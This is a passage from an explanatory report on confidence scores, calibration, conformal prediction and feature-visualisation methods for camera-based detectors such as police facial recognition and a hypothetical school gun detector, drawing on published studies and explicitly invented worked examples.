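The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of the force's live facial recognition, gives a minimum threshold of 0.64 for each deployment. A threshold of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the match is right. Essex Police use different software, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* describes tests of it at a threshold of 55. The two numbers are on different scales, so an officer who moved between the forces could not compare them. Some vendors add to the confusion by assigning each pair of faces a "confidence score", including Amazon Rekognition and the other cloud services examined in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025).

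Even within one system, the same similarity score can imply different chances of a correct match for different people. Brown and Russell explain in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) that training pushes pictures of the same person closer together than pictures of different people, but does not set how likely a match is at any particular distance. Pictures of people from groups with little training data tend to end up in sparse regions, where distances are less reliable. In one of their tests, a standard calibration method overestimated the chance that a match between Asian faces was right and underestimated it for white faces.

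Brown and Russell's remedy calibrates with the position of the two faces as well as their similarity. The results vary. On one benchmark, at a rate of one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people, the original system found 61.7 per cent of true matches, while one version of the remedy found 64.9 per cent and another 60.7 per cent. A watchlist makes a false match more likely, because each of its thousands of photographs could produce one.

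Police forces often report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces, or 0.0003 per cent. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, gives figures for the British Transport Police in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives figures for a trial in Western Australia.

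| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 99.5% |
| British Transport Police | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| Western Australia Police | Over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 96% |

The false-alert rate per face is a poor guide to whether an alert is correct. The two British forces have the same rate, but almost all of one force's alerts were right, while the other force's only alert, a very small sample, was wrong. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, one of the Metropolitan Police's nine alerts was false, though the logged false-alert rate was 0.01 per cent.

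The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition does much better than the invented gun detector, partly because the base rate is higher. Roughly one face in 1,500 produced a true alert, compared with one gun in a million people. The police had too few false alerts to draw firm conclusions about bias. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, and that the force did not consider the imbalance statistically significant.

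Laboratory error rates may not hold on the street either. Biometric Update cites a National Physical Laboratory evaluation of the Essex software that found one false match in about 5,700 searches. At that rate, the 353,000 faces scanned since deployments resumed would have produced about 62 false alerts, but the company reports none. The force may use a stricter threshold than the laboratory did, or it may have failed to recognise some errors. Thirty of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, and the announcement does not explain how anyone confirmed that those were correct.

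### A poor picture or an unfamiliar one

Two alerts with the same score can be uncertain for different reasons. In one picture, taken at dusk, the object is a blur twelve pixels wide, and a gun and a phone would look the same. In the other, the object is clear, but it's an umbrella handle unlike anything in the training pictures. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training pictures can reduce only the epistemic kind.

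If the object is blurred, the operator should check another frame or another camera, which may show what it is. If the object is clear but unfamiliar to the network, the operator can probably identify it more reliably than the network can, and should give the score little weight.

A detector can learn to estimate the first kind of uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) used a detector that gives a variance for each edge of its box. Earlier work they cite found that this variance correlates with poor image quality, distance and partly hidden objects. Estimating it takes only one run of the network. But the variance measures uncertainty about where the box belongs, and a detector can place a box precisely around a bag of crisps and still label the bag a gun.

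One way to estimate the second kind of uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting points, and compare their scores. Suppose five networks score one object at 0.87, 0.91, 0.34, 0.88 and 0.42, and all score another at about 0.68. Both objects average about 0.68, but the disagreement over the first suggests that the training pictures did not provide enough information to identify it.

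Ensembles can still be unreliable, because networks trained on the same pictures can share the same mistake. If none of those pictures contained crisps, all five networks might label crisps as a gun with high confidence. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites an earlier test in which an ensemble's ranges for an object's position were meant to contain the true box 90 per cent of the time, but did so only 21 per cent of the time. Running several networks on every frame also takes a lot of computing power.

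A system can also test directly whether its input is unfamiliar. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) studied a camera-based predictor of safety under darkness, blur and other changes. The predictor's ability to rank cases correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.944 to 0.676 in the dark. Its own confidence barely distinguished the changed pictures from ordinary ones, at 0.543 or lower on the same scale. Measures from a separate model of what the camera normally sees distinguished them much better.

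The engineer can set the limit for "unfamiliar" so that the system flags, say, 5 per cent of ordinary pictures. That rate holds only while ordinary pictures stay the same, and it doesn't guarantee what share of strange pictures the system will catch. The system would probably not flag a well-lit picture of a student with a bag of crisps as unfamiliar.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels in place of one score. Using the invented four-label detector, an engineer who wants the correct label in at least 90 per cent of sets would proceed as follows:

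1. Take 99 pictures with known contents that played no part in training.
2. For each picture, subtract the score of the correct label from 1, so that bad predictions get high values.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new picture, list every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07.

The crisps picture scored 0.87 for "handgun" and 0.08 for "snack packet", so the alert would read "handgun or snack packet". This gives the operator a specific alternative to check, which "87%" doesn't.

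The guarantee holds for any network, though a bad one produces longer lists. It assumes that the calibration pictures and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any of the statistics. Ries and colleagues compared two ways of building the lists on driving pictures. Both almost always included the right label, but one listed 3.5 labels on average and the other 1.8.

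The coverage guarantee is an average over all pictures. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that it does not hold for each class separately. Among the million people, only one of whom has a gun, a system that never listed "handgun" could still be right 99.9999 per cent of the time. About 101 of those people set off an alert, so the prediction sets could be wrong for every alert while the system still met the guarantee overall. A vendor who advertises "90 per cent coverage" should say whether the figure applies to guns and to alerts.

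A related method, conformal risk control, sets the alert threshold so as to limit misses. It chooses the highest threshold for which

n / (n + 1) × average share missed + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ allowed share

where n is the number of calibration pictures. If the limit is 20 per cent and n is 99, the detector may miss an average of 19.2 per cent in calibration. The small margin allows for the limited number of pictures.

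### When night falls or the camera changes

Taylor and colleagues tested this method on a driving detector, with a 20 per cent limit on missed objects. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per picture. These were street scenes with many road users, so the numbers would differ for guns, but an operator could not handle even one false alarm per picture. Separate thresholds also require information about the conditions, and the team did not manage to isolate fog using the camera alone.

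Face matching has a similar problem. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that a threshold that worked on good pictures let through only 0.6 to 1.7 per cent of genuine matches on one set of degraded pictures. An operator would see hardly any alerts and might assume that no wanted people had passed.

A system's confidence scores can be too high or too low. *RoboJev* (2026), which judges from camera pictures whether a robot has completed a task, had a calibration error of 0.032 in its familiar setting and 0.148 in new ones, where it was often too cautious. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a detector in a new setting may become overconfident for some classes or object sizes and underconfident for others. Applying the same correction to every score might therefore make some of them worse.

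| Method | What it provides | Assumption | Effect of a new camera, night or fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scores that match outcomes on average | Test pictures resemble those in use | Scores become too high or too low |
| Ensemble | A measure of disagreement, with no guarantee | Networks disagree when they are wrong | All the networks may make the same mistake |
| Test for unfamiliar input | A known rate of flags on ordinary pictures | Ordinary pictures stay the same | It may flag everything, or miss the change |
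| Conformal prediction | The right label in a stated share of sets | Old and new pictures are exchangeable | The stated share no longer holds |

The most reliable way to restore the guarantee is to recalibrate with labelled pictures from the new setting. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, 1,000 such pictures were enough. Ries and colleagues maintained their coverage on a dataset the detector had not trained on, but apparently by calibrating on part of it. A school with a new camera could film thousands of bags and phones in a week, but it would have to stage scenes to get pictures of guns.

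Engineers can also give more weight to old calibration pictures that resemble the new conditions, or to the most recent ones, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes. Weighting by resemblance requires the right weights and an unchanged relationship between pictures and labels. It also requires some relevant pictures, so it can't adapt a set taken entirely in daytime to night conditions. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that calibrating without any labels from the new setting is harder because the usual methods depend on them.

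### The weights are uncertain too

An explanation has its own uncertainty, which isn't shown in a heat map or a line like "Object 0.593". Some of it comes from random sampling. RISE and most Shapley tools use this, so two runs on the same picture give slightly different results. In the crisps example, the object added between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on the order of the parts. An estimate from ten random orders would usually fall within 0.05 of the exact weight, and one from 1,000 orders within 0.005. The third decimal place in "0.593" is meaningless unless the tool calculated every order or sampled a great many.

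Taking more samples doesn't help with the choice of mask. The object's weight was 0.593 with the grey cover and 0.255 with the blur. These weights measure different things, so it would be wrong to average them or present them as the ends of a margin of error.

Retraining is a third source of variation. Suppose an engineer trains the gun detector five times and calculates the grey-cover weights for each version:

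| Version | Object | Posture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The engineer could report ranges of 0.35 to 0.66 for the object and 0.15 to 0.44 for the posture, and add that the object counted more in four of the five versions. If version 1 raised the alert, different weights in the other four don't make its weights wrong. Comparing the versions shows whether the same training would reliably produce a detector that relies on the object. An auditor needs that information to decide whether to blame one faulty version or the training pictures. For an operator with a minute to decide, a warning that the explanation is unstable would be enough.

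### One figure for the operator

If an alert has room for only one number, it should show how many similar past alerts were real, such as "Of the last 318 alerts like this one, 3 showed a gun." That is the same 1 in 106 as in the invented example. The count reflects both the base rate and the detector's errors, and it works for faces and behaviour as well as guns. Experiments would have to test whether operators judge alerts better when they see this figure.

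An alert can show how many similar past alerts were real only if someone records how every alert turned out, including the cancelled ones. Similar alerts should come from the same version of the software, with similar light and a similar score, but groups this narrow contain few alerts. If none of the last 300 similar alerts was real, the true share of real alerts could still be as high as about 1 per cent, so the alert should show "0 of 300" rather than "0%". The figure also leaves out guns the system missed, because they never produced alerts.

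The share of alerts reported as real should depend on who receives the alert. Suppose reviewers cancel 90 of the 100 false alarms in the invented example and never cancel an alert for a real gun. Nearly 9 per cent of the alerts they pass on are then real (0.95 / (0.95 + 10)). A principal or police officer should see that figure, while the first reviewer should see 1 in 106.

A low figure is not a reason to ignore an alert. Taylor and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which detections to keep, where λ is the number of false alarms someone would accept to avoid one miss:

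keep the detection if its probability ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

The same rule applies to each step after an alert. A school might accept 200 needless looks at a picture to avoid missing one gun, so an alert would be worth a look if the probability of a real gun were at least 1 in 201. It might accept only four needless armed responses, which would require a probability of at least 1 in 5. In the invented example, the alert's probability of 1 in 106 is high enough to justify looking at the picture. After review, the probability is nearly 9 per cent, which is still too low to justify sending armed police on its own.

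## Feature visualisation: what it shows and where it fails

A heat map or confidence figure describes one alert, but an engineer who wants to prevent false alarms also needs to know what the detector responds to in general. Feature visualisation is one way to find out. Software generates an image that activates a chosen unit in the detector as strongly as possible, and the engineer studies it for clues to what that unit responds to.

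A heat map is computed from the frame that set off the alert, but feature visualisation starts from random noise, so its result would be the same if the student had never walked past the camera.

### How software generates the image

The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and its usual name is activation maximisation. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), writes it as an optimisation problem:

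x* = arg max a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's output for an image x, and x* is the image that makes this output as large as possible. Nobody can try every image, so the software improves one in small steps:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives the effect of each pixel on the unit, and η sets the step size. The network's parameters stay fixed, and only the picture changes.

The edge unit from the first section, with −1 down its left column and +1 down its right, gives a small example of the steps. If the starting patch has a brightness of 120 on the left and 130 on the right, the output is 3 × (130 − 120) = 30. The gradient is −1 for each left pixel and +1 for each right pixel. With a step size of 10, the next patch has 110 on the left and 140 on the right, and the output is 90. After 13 steps, the left column is black (0), the right column is white (255), and the output is at its maximum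 of 765. The middle column has a gradient of 0, so it keeps its random starting values. Larger images also keep some of their random starting values, which a viewer can mistake for something the unit responds to.

For a deep unit, the search may stop at an image that activates the unit more than similar images do, even if a very different image would activate it more. Another starting point may lead to a different result. The engineer also has to choose the right number to maximise. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) maximise a label's z rather than its softmax score, because the score can also rise when the evidence for other labels falls. In the invented four-label detector, lowering the z for "snack packet" from 0.6 to −3 would raise the "handgun" score from 0.87 to 0.94 without making the image look more like a gun.

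### Penalties and random shifts

Without further constraints, the method usually produces an image that activates the unit strongly but looks like coloured static, which no person can interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the gradient, which often favours very fine patterns. Photographs consist mostly of broader areas of light and dark, while a network can respond to fine patterns that people barely see.

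Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λ × R(x)]

R(x) might measure roughness, meaning how much neighbouring pixels differ, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose a speckled image gives an output of 12 with a roughness of 9, and a smoother one gives 8 with a roughness of 2. The speckled image scores higher with λ at 0.5 (7.5 to 7), but the smoother one scores higher with λ at 1 (6 to 3). The network is the same in both cases, so the image the engineer sees depends partly on their choice of λ. A strong penalty can also remove sharp edges that the unit responds to.

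Random transformations also remove speckle. At each step, the software shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before it calculates the gradient. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working after a small shift, but a barrel remains recognisable. The search therefore favours images that do well on average over many changes.

### From static to recognisable objects

The early images were hard to recognise, so *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new penalties to make them clearer. It also introduced a tool that showed a network's units responding live to a webcam. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) included images for every channel of a network called GoogLeNet, where a channel is a set of copies of one unit spread across the picture. Google Research's short post about the article, also titled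 *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the progression through the layers from edges to parts of objects.

Olah's method builds the image by adding up waves, which are striped patterns of different widths and directions, instead of adjusting pixels directly. Enough of these patterns together can reproduce any picture. The method boosts the broad stripes, which reduces speckle. It worked on GoogLeNet but gave poor results on deeper networks, no matter how many transformations researchers added.

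In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) compared the generated images with photographs and found too much energy in the fine stripes. Their method, MACO, separates the strength of each set of stripes (its magnitude) from the position of its light and dark bands (its phase). It fixes the magnitudes at the average for real photographs and lets the search change only the phases, which people mostly rely on to recognise objects. This makes the penalty unnecessary and reduces the random transformations to two, cropping and added noise.

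The images became easier to recognise, at least for other networks. Fel and colleagues generated images from one deep network and tested them on another, which assigned the intended label to 93 per cent of MACO's images and 25 per cent of those from Olah's method. But an image that looks natural does not necessarily activate the unit most. In another of their tests, leaving out the cropping and the noise raised the unit's output from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images look less like photographs.

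A more recent method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), starts from a set of real reference pictures, such as training photographs of one label, and records how strongly the channels in a few layers respond to them. It then adjusts a generated image until the channels' responses to it have a similar distribution, and does little to maximise those responses. For one network, CLIP, a separate image model, gave the right label to 67 per cent of VITAL's images and 13 per cent of MACO's, compared with 69 per cent of real photographs.

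That is a large improvement in legibility, but it creates a risk for a gun detector. If most reference photographs of handguns show a hand, the hand will activate many channels in the earlier layers, and a matching image will probably contain one even if the "handgun" unit ignores it. Görgün and colleagues recognise the general problem, giving the example of a unit for a bird's beak, whose pictures often include grass. They reduce the problem by weighting each response by its relevance to the chosen unit, and they do this mainly for units inside the network. The weights come from an attribution method, so an error in the attribution can carry over into the image.

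The same doubt is stronger when an image generator produces the picture. The result may look like a photograph, but Fel and colleagues point out that nobody can separate what the network contributed from what the generator did. A generator trained on photographs of guns might add fingers round the grip because those photographs often included them.

### A hand in the "handgun" image

Suppose an engineer visualises the "handgun" unit of the invented detector and sees a dark angular shape with fingers around it. Most guns in the training pictures were probably in someone's hand, so the network may have learned to treat a gripping hand as evidence of a gun. This would be a shortcut, a cue that worked in training but has no necessary connection to the object. Similarly, Görgün and colleagues found that one of the units that mattered most for the label "pineapple" appeared to respond to groups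 of fruit, which often surround a pineapple in the training photographs.

The generated image only suggests the shortcut. To test it, the engineer could stage four kinds of scene and average the detector's scores. These results are invented:

| Scene | Average "handgun" score |
|---|---|
| Gun in a hand | 0.93 |
| Gun on a table | 0.58 |
| Crisps in a hand | 0.71 |
| Crisps on a table | 0.04 |

The hand adds 0.67 to the score for the crisps and 0.35 to the score for the gun. Without the hand, the gun's average score falls well below the alert threshold of 0.80, so the shortcut would cause missed guns as well as false alarms. The developer could respond by adding training pictures of guns without hands and of hands with harmless objects.

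An image with no hand in it would be much weaker evidence about whether the detector responds to hands. The search finds one way to get a very high output, and a long barrel might be enough for that. A closed hand could still raise the output enough for a bag of crisps to cross the threshold.

Confirmation bias can also mislead the engineer. Someone who already suspects the hand may see fingers in any row of pale curves. Asking a colleague who doesn't know the label to describe the image first would help.

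### What people can predict from the images

If a generated image explains a unit, it should help a person predict how the unit responds to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels throughout GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that barely activated it. They had to pick the one with the strong activation, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

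In the main experiment, ten participants were given references that were either images generated by Olah's method or real photographs that strongly activated the channel. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with the generated images and 92 per cent with the photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and expected the generated images to beat them.

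A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many reference images people saw. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for generated images and 73 per cent for photographs. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it, which suggests that more training alone may not enable operators to read such images.

The 82 per cent is close to a best case because Borowski and colleagues chose photographs from the two extremes of each channel's range, and most camera frames would fall in between. The task also doesn't show whether people knew what caused the response. If every strong photograph shows a dog's face, a participant can choose the next dog correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole head.

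Generated images should have an advantage in showing what causes a unit to activate, because the search keeps only what raises the unit's output. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and had to decide which copy activated the unit more. For a gun detector, the equivalent question would be whether covering the hand or covering the bag lowers the output more.

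Five groups of 50 crowdworkers each had a different kind of help:

- Generated images: nine images from Olah's method.
- Natural images: nine photographs that strongly activated the unit.
- Mixed images: five such photographs and four generated images.
- Blurred images: photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.
- No reference images.

People with generated images were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people with no references. The other three kinds of help led to 66 to 67 per cent accuracy, which was not significantly different from the result with generated images. The two researchers, who knew the task best, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

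Even the gain of seven points looks small compared with what some simple rules achieved. Choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object was still visible was correct 63 per cent of the time, without any information about the unit. People did well with almost any kind of reference when the unit's feature was obvious, such as a pattern of yellow and black, but for most units they did only slightly better than chance.

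These results come from Olah's method on a fairly old network, so newer methods might do better. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 participants, three networks and units from the output layer. People chose correctly significantly more often with images from MACO, a newer method, than with Olah's. Olah's images gave no significant improvement over having no image. The units of a vision transformer were harder to understand than those of the other two networks.

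Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 people. In the hardest part, participants saw a generated image and wrote down what they thought it showed, and the researchers measured how close each answer was in meaning to the real label. VITAL's median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. But recognising a label is easier than predicting the network's response. An engineer who generates an image for "handgun" already knows the label and wants to know whether the network also relies on the hand holding the gun.

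Fel and colleagues' study had no group that saw natural photographs, and the main study of VITAL used photographs only as the standard for judging the generated images. The two studies therefore show that newer generated images are better than older ones, but not that they are better than a few well-chosen photographs.

### Whether the network handles generated images normally

A person can misread an accurate image, but the image may also be a poor guide to the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test pictures. Their formal version runs the other way:

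there are units u and v with m(u) = m(v), although u and v behave differently

where m(u) is the image that the method produces for unit u. In the verbal definition, one behaviour can have two images. In the formal one, two behaviours share an image. In either case, a person cannot safely infer the behaviour from the image.

Geirhos and colleagues show that whoever controls a network can make its generated images misleading while barely changing how it handles ordinary pictures. They don't expect such tampering to be common, so they also examined a network that hadn't been altered in this way.

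The test tracks which units a picture activates as it passes through the network. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, because both contain fur, ears and paws. A good generated image for "cat" should activate those units too. If it produces a high "cat" output through quite different units, it is weak evidence of how the network recognises real cats.

For each layer of GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the units' outputs for two pictures. They made three comparisons: photographs with the same label, photographs with different labels, and photographs with the generated image for their label. They then put the result on a common scale:

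normalised similarity = (s_generated − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

A value of 1 means the network processes the generated image as it would another photograph with that label. A value of 0 means the image has no more in common with those photographs than an unrelated picture would. Suppose in one layer of the gun detector, two handgun photographs have a correlation of 0.40, a handgun and an umbrella have 0.10, and a handgun photograph and the generated image have 0.13. The normalised similarity is (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.1.

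In GoogLeNet, the similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph. But the middle layers are supposed to contain units that respond to parts of objects, and the generated images activated few of the same units there as the photographs did, so they produced a high final output through different intermediate steps.

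This is serious evidence against using such an image to explain how a detector processes camera frames. However, it comes from one network, Olah's method and units in the last layer, so it doesn't establish whether newer methods have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running the same check on any new method. VITAL works by making the responses in some layers resemble those to real pictures, so a good result in those layers would be expected, and only the other layers would test it properly.

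### What a maximum can reveal

Better images might pass this check and still not describe the unit, because a function's maximum gives little information about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this as a theorem. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and gives an output between 0 and 1. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, so the user knows which images produce the highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. They then ask how well the user can predict f(x) for a new image x.

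One safe strategy is always to guess the midpoint:

guess = (f_max + f_min) / 2

The error can then never exceed half the range. By the theorem, no other way of using the two images guarantees a smaller maximum error. For every unit, there is another with the same visualisation on which the user's prediction is off by at least half the range for some image. A companion result shows that the user can't be sure of answering even an easier question correctly, namely whether the output for a new image will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

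Two invented units make the reason clear. Both respond to one thing, the sharpness of a fold, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Sharpness of the fold | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both unit A and unit B, feature visualisation shows a perfectly sharp fold at the top of the range and no fold at the bottom. But a slightly creased crisp bag with a sharpness of 0.2 would strongly activate unit A and barely affect unit B. A detector that relied on unit A would therefore produce many more false alarms from crisp bags than one that relied on unit B.

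In both units the output only rises as the fold gets sharper, and the theorem holds even with that restriction. It also covers neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way to reduce their errors on examples. If a unit has more than one input, knowing that it is a simple weighted sum isn't enough to work out its response to each input from the visualisation. Suppose f = 0.9 × barrel + 0.1 × hand for one unit, and f = 0.1 × barrel + 0.9 × hand for another. Both reach their maximum with a barrel and a hand, so they have the same visualisation, yet a hand alone gives 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The engineer wanted to know how much the hand in the "handgun" image mattered, and the visualisation doesn't show this.

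Of the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues list, the guarantee holds fully only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input, and no camera detector is that simple. It holds partly in one other case, when the user knows a limit, L, on how steeply the output can change. If L is small enough, the user can tell whether the output for a new image is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

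The theorem is consistent with the 82 per cent in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. It rules out a guarantee for every unit and every image, but people can still do well on average with the units of a real network, especially on extreme photographs. It also doesn't account for other information the user may have, such as natural examples or results from staged scenes. But an engineer who has only the generated image can't tell whether it is a reliable guide to that unit's behaviour.

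### Units with several meanings

The invented detector had a unit that responded to both gun barrels and the folded edge of a crisp packet. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Suppose the unit's highest output is 9 for a barrel and 6 for a fold. Activation maximisation searches for an image that produces the highest output, so the result shows a barrel and the engineer labels the unit "barrel". When a crisp packet later activates the unit at 6, anyone relying on that label may wrongly conclude that the network detected a barrel.

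Generating several different images for one unit can help. Zhu and Cangelosi describe an earlier method that produces a separate image for each kind of picture that activates the unit. The engineer still has to guess how many kinds there are, and can easily miss a rare one, such as crisp packets in a collection with few snacks. It is also unclear how far below the unit's maximum output to search. Borowski and colleagues mention the criticism that maximisation leaves out features that produce, say, 70 per cent of that maximum.

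The reverse also happens, when a network spreads one meaning over several units. Here is a small invented case with two units:

| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Umbrella | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Phone | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Unit 1 responds equally to guns and umbrellas, and unit 2 to guns and phones. Neither unit can identify a gun on its own, but their sum is twice as high for a gun as for an umbrella or a phone, and the next layer can use that difference. An engineer who visualised the units one at a time would see two confusing images and miss that the units identify guns together.

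A modern network has dozens of layers, each with hundreds or thousands of units. Every layer can combine the outputs of earlier layers in new ways, so the number of possible combinations grows with depth. Later layers therefore tend to represent the concepts that matter most to an investigator, but they are also the hardest to visualise.

Software can generate an image for a combination of units as easily as for one unit, by maximising a weighted sum of their outputs. Choosing the weights is harder. The CRAFT method, described earlier, finds useful combinations automatically, and Fel uses MACO to generate an image for each. The image appears beside patches of real photographs that activate the same combination, which makes it easier to check the name a person gives the combination.

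### Photographs beside the generated images

Showing generated images alongside real photographs is common practice, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it. It takes little effort and can expose a misleading generated image. If the generated image for a unit shows a barrel but half the photographs show snack packets, the engineer knows the unit responds to more than one kind of object.

In the one experiment that directly tested showing people feature visualisations and photographs together, by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw both made no better predictions than people who saw only one kind of image. Photographs are also hard to interpret because things that occur together in the world appear together in them. Nearly every photograph that activates a "handgun" unit might contain both a gun and a hand, so the engineer still couldn't tell which one the unit responds to.

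Camera systems also present practical obstacles. A police force without the vendor's training pictures could run its own footage through the detector and save the frames that activate a unit most. But the vendor would have to give access to the unit's output, and the saved frames would show real people who had done nothing wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to untangle mixed units. It takes the outputs of one layer, rewrites them as a list of features, and then reconstructs the original outputs from the list. Training reduces the sum

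reconstruction error + λ × Σ |feature j|

The last term penalises each active feature, so most features stay at or near zero for any one picture. Researchers hope the few active features each have a clear meaning, such as "barrel" or "closed hand", even if no single unit in the layer does.

Most of this work has been on language models, but *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applies it to image classifiers. In a network trained on ten easily distinguished labels, activation maximisation of one feature started from noise and produced vague circles, then objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Another feature responded to towers, and was active for both churches and tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps.

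The tower feature is of most interest for false alarms, because Flovik also tested what it did. The method reduces the network's own parameters according to how much they carry the feature:

new parameter = old parameter × max(0, 1 − α × |c|)

Here c is the feature's share in the layer output that the parameter multiplies, and α sets the strength of the change. When α is 2, a parameter keeps 40 per cent of its value if c is 0.3 and falls to zero if c is 0.6. Suppressing the tower feature made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, which it could also identify by features such as stained glass and steeples.

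The developer of a gun detector could follow the same steps. They could look for a feature that seems to respond to closed hands, generate an image and collect photographs to check that it does, then suppress the feature and rerun the staged scenes. If the scores fell for crisps but not for guns, the detector was using the closed hand as a shortcut it didn't need. The suppression test is much stronger evidence than the generated image.

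The test doesn't always isolate one feature, because several features can depend on the same parameters. Suppressing the tower feature also made the network slightly better at recognising chain saws, which Flovik attributes to a false association from training. Ten distinct labels are also an easy case. With 100 labels, more features were shared between labels and the edits had larger side effects, and a school camera's pictures are even more varied than that.

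A feature may not have one fixed meaning either. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises autoencoder features in diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. One feature was most often active at three points in this process. At two of them, both the generated images and the matching pictures from the dataset clearly showed a human figure, and the generated images did so whatever the random starting point. At the third, the generated images were plain, possibly because the feature's highest activation there was only 1.8, compared with 6.7 and 3.4 at the other two. This is one feature in a different kind of model, but it suggests checking a feature's meaning under every condition in which it is active, which for a gun detector might include daylight, dusk and infrared.

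So far, the evidence for autoencoder features in vision is mainly selected examples and editing tests. An experiment like Borowski and colleagues' would show whether the features help people predict what a network does. It should again include plain photographs for comparison.

### Networks that are easier to read

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers should either move away from maximisation or build networks with enough known structure to make the images reliable. One such structure is a limit on how much a small change in the input can change the output. There are signs that this helps. Networks trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture produce less speckled feature visualisations, and Fel's thesis links a strict limit of this kind to explanations that agree better with human reasoning.

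The limit would have to be very strict to provide the partial guarantee in the theorem. If two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1, differ by 0.1 in every value, the straight-line distance between them is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. Even with a limit of L = 1, a unit's output could go from its minimum to its maximum within a distance of 1, so the network could respond in opposite ways to two pictures that look fairly similar.

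A concept bottleneck model, described earlier, avoids the problem only in its final step. Feature visualisation would have the same difficulties with its "barrel" score as with any other deep unit.

### A tool for developers

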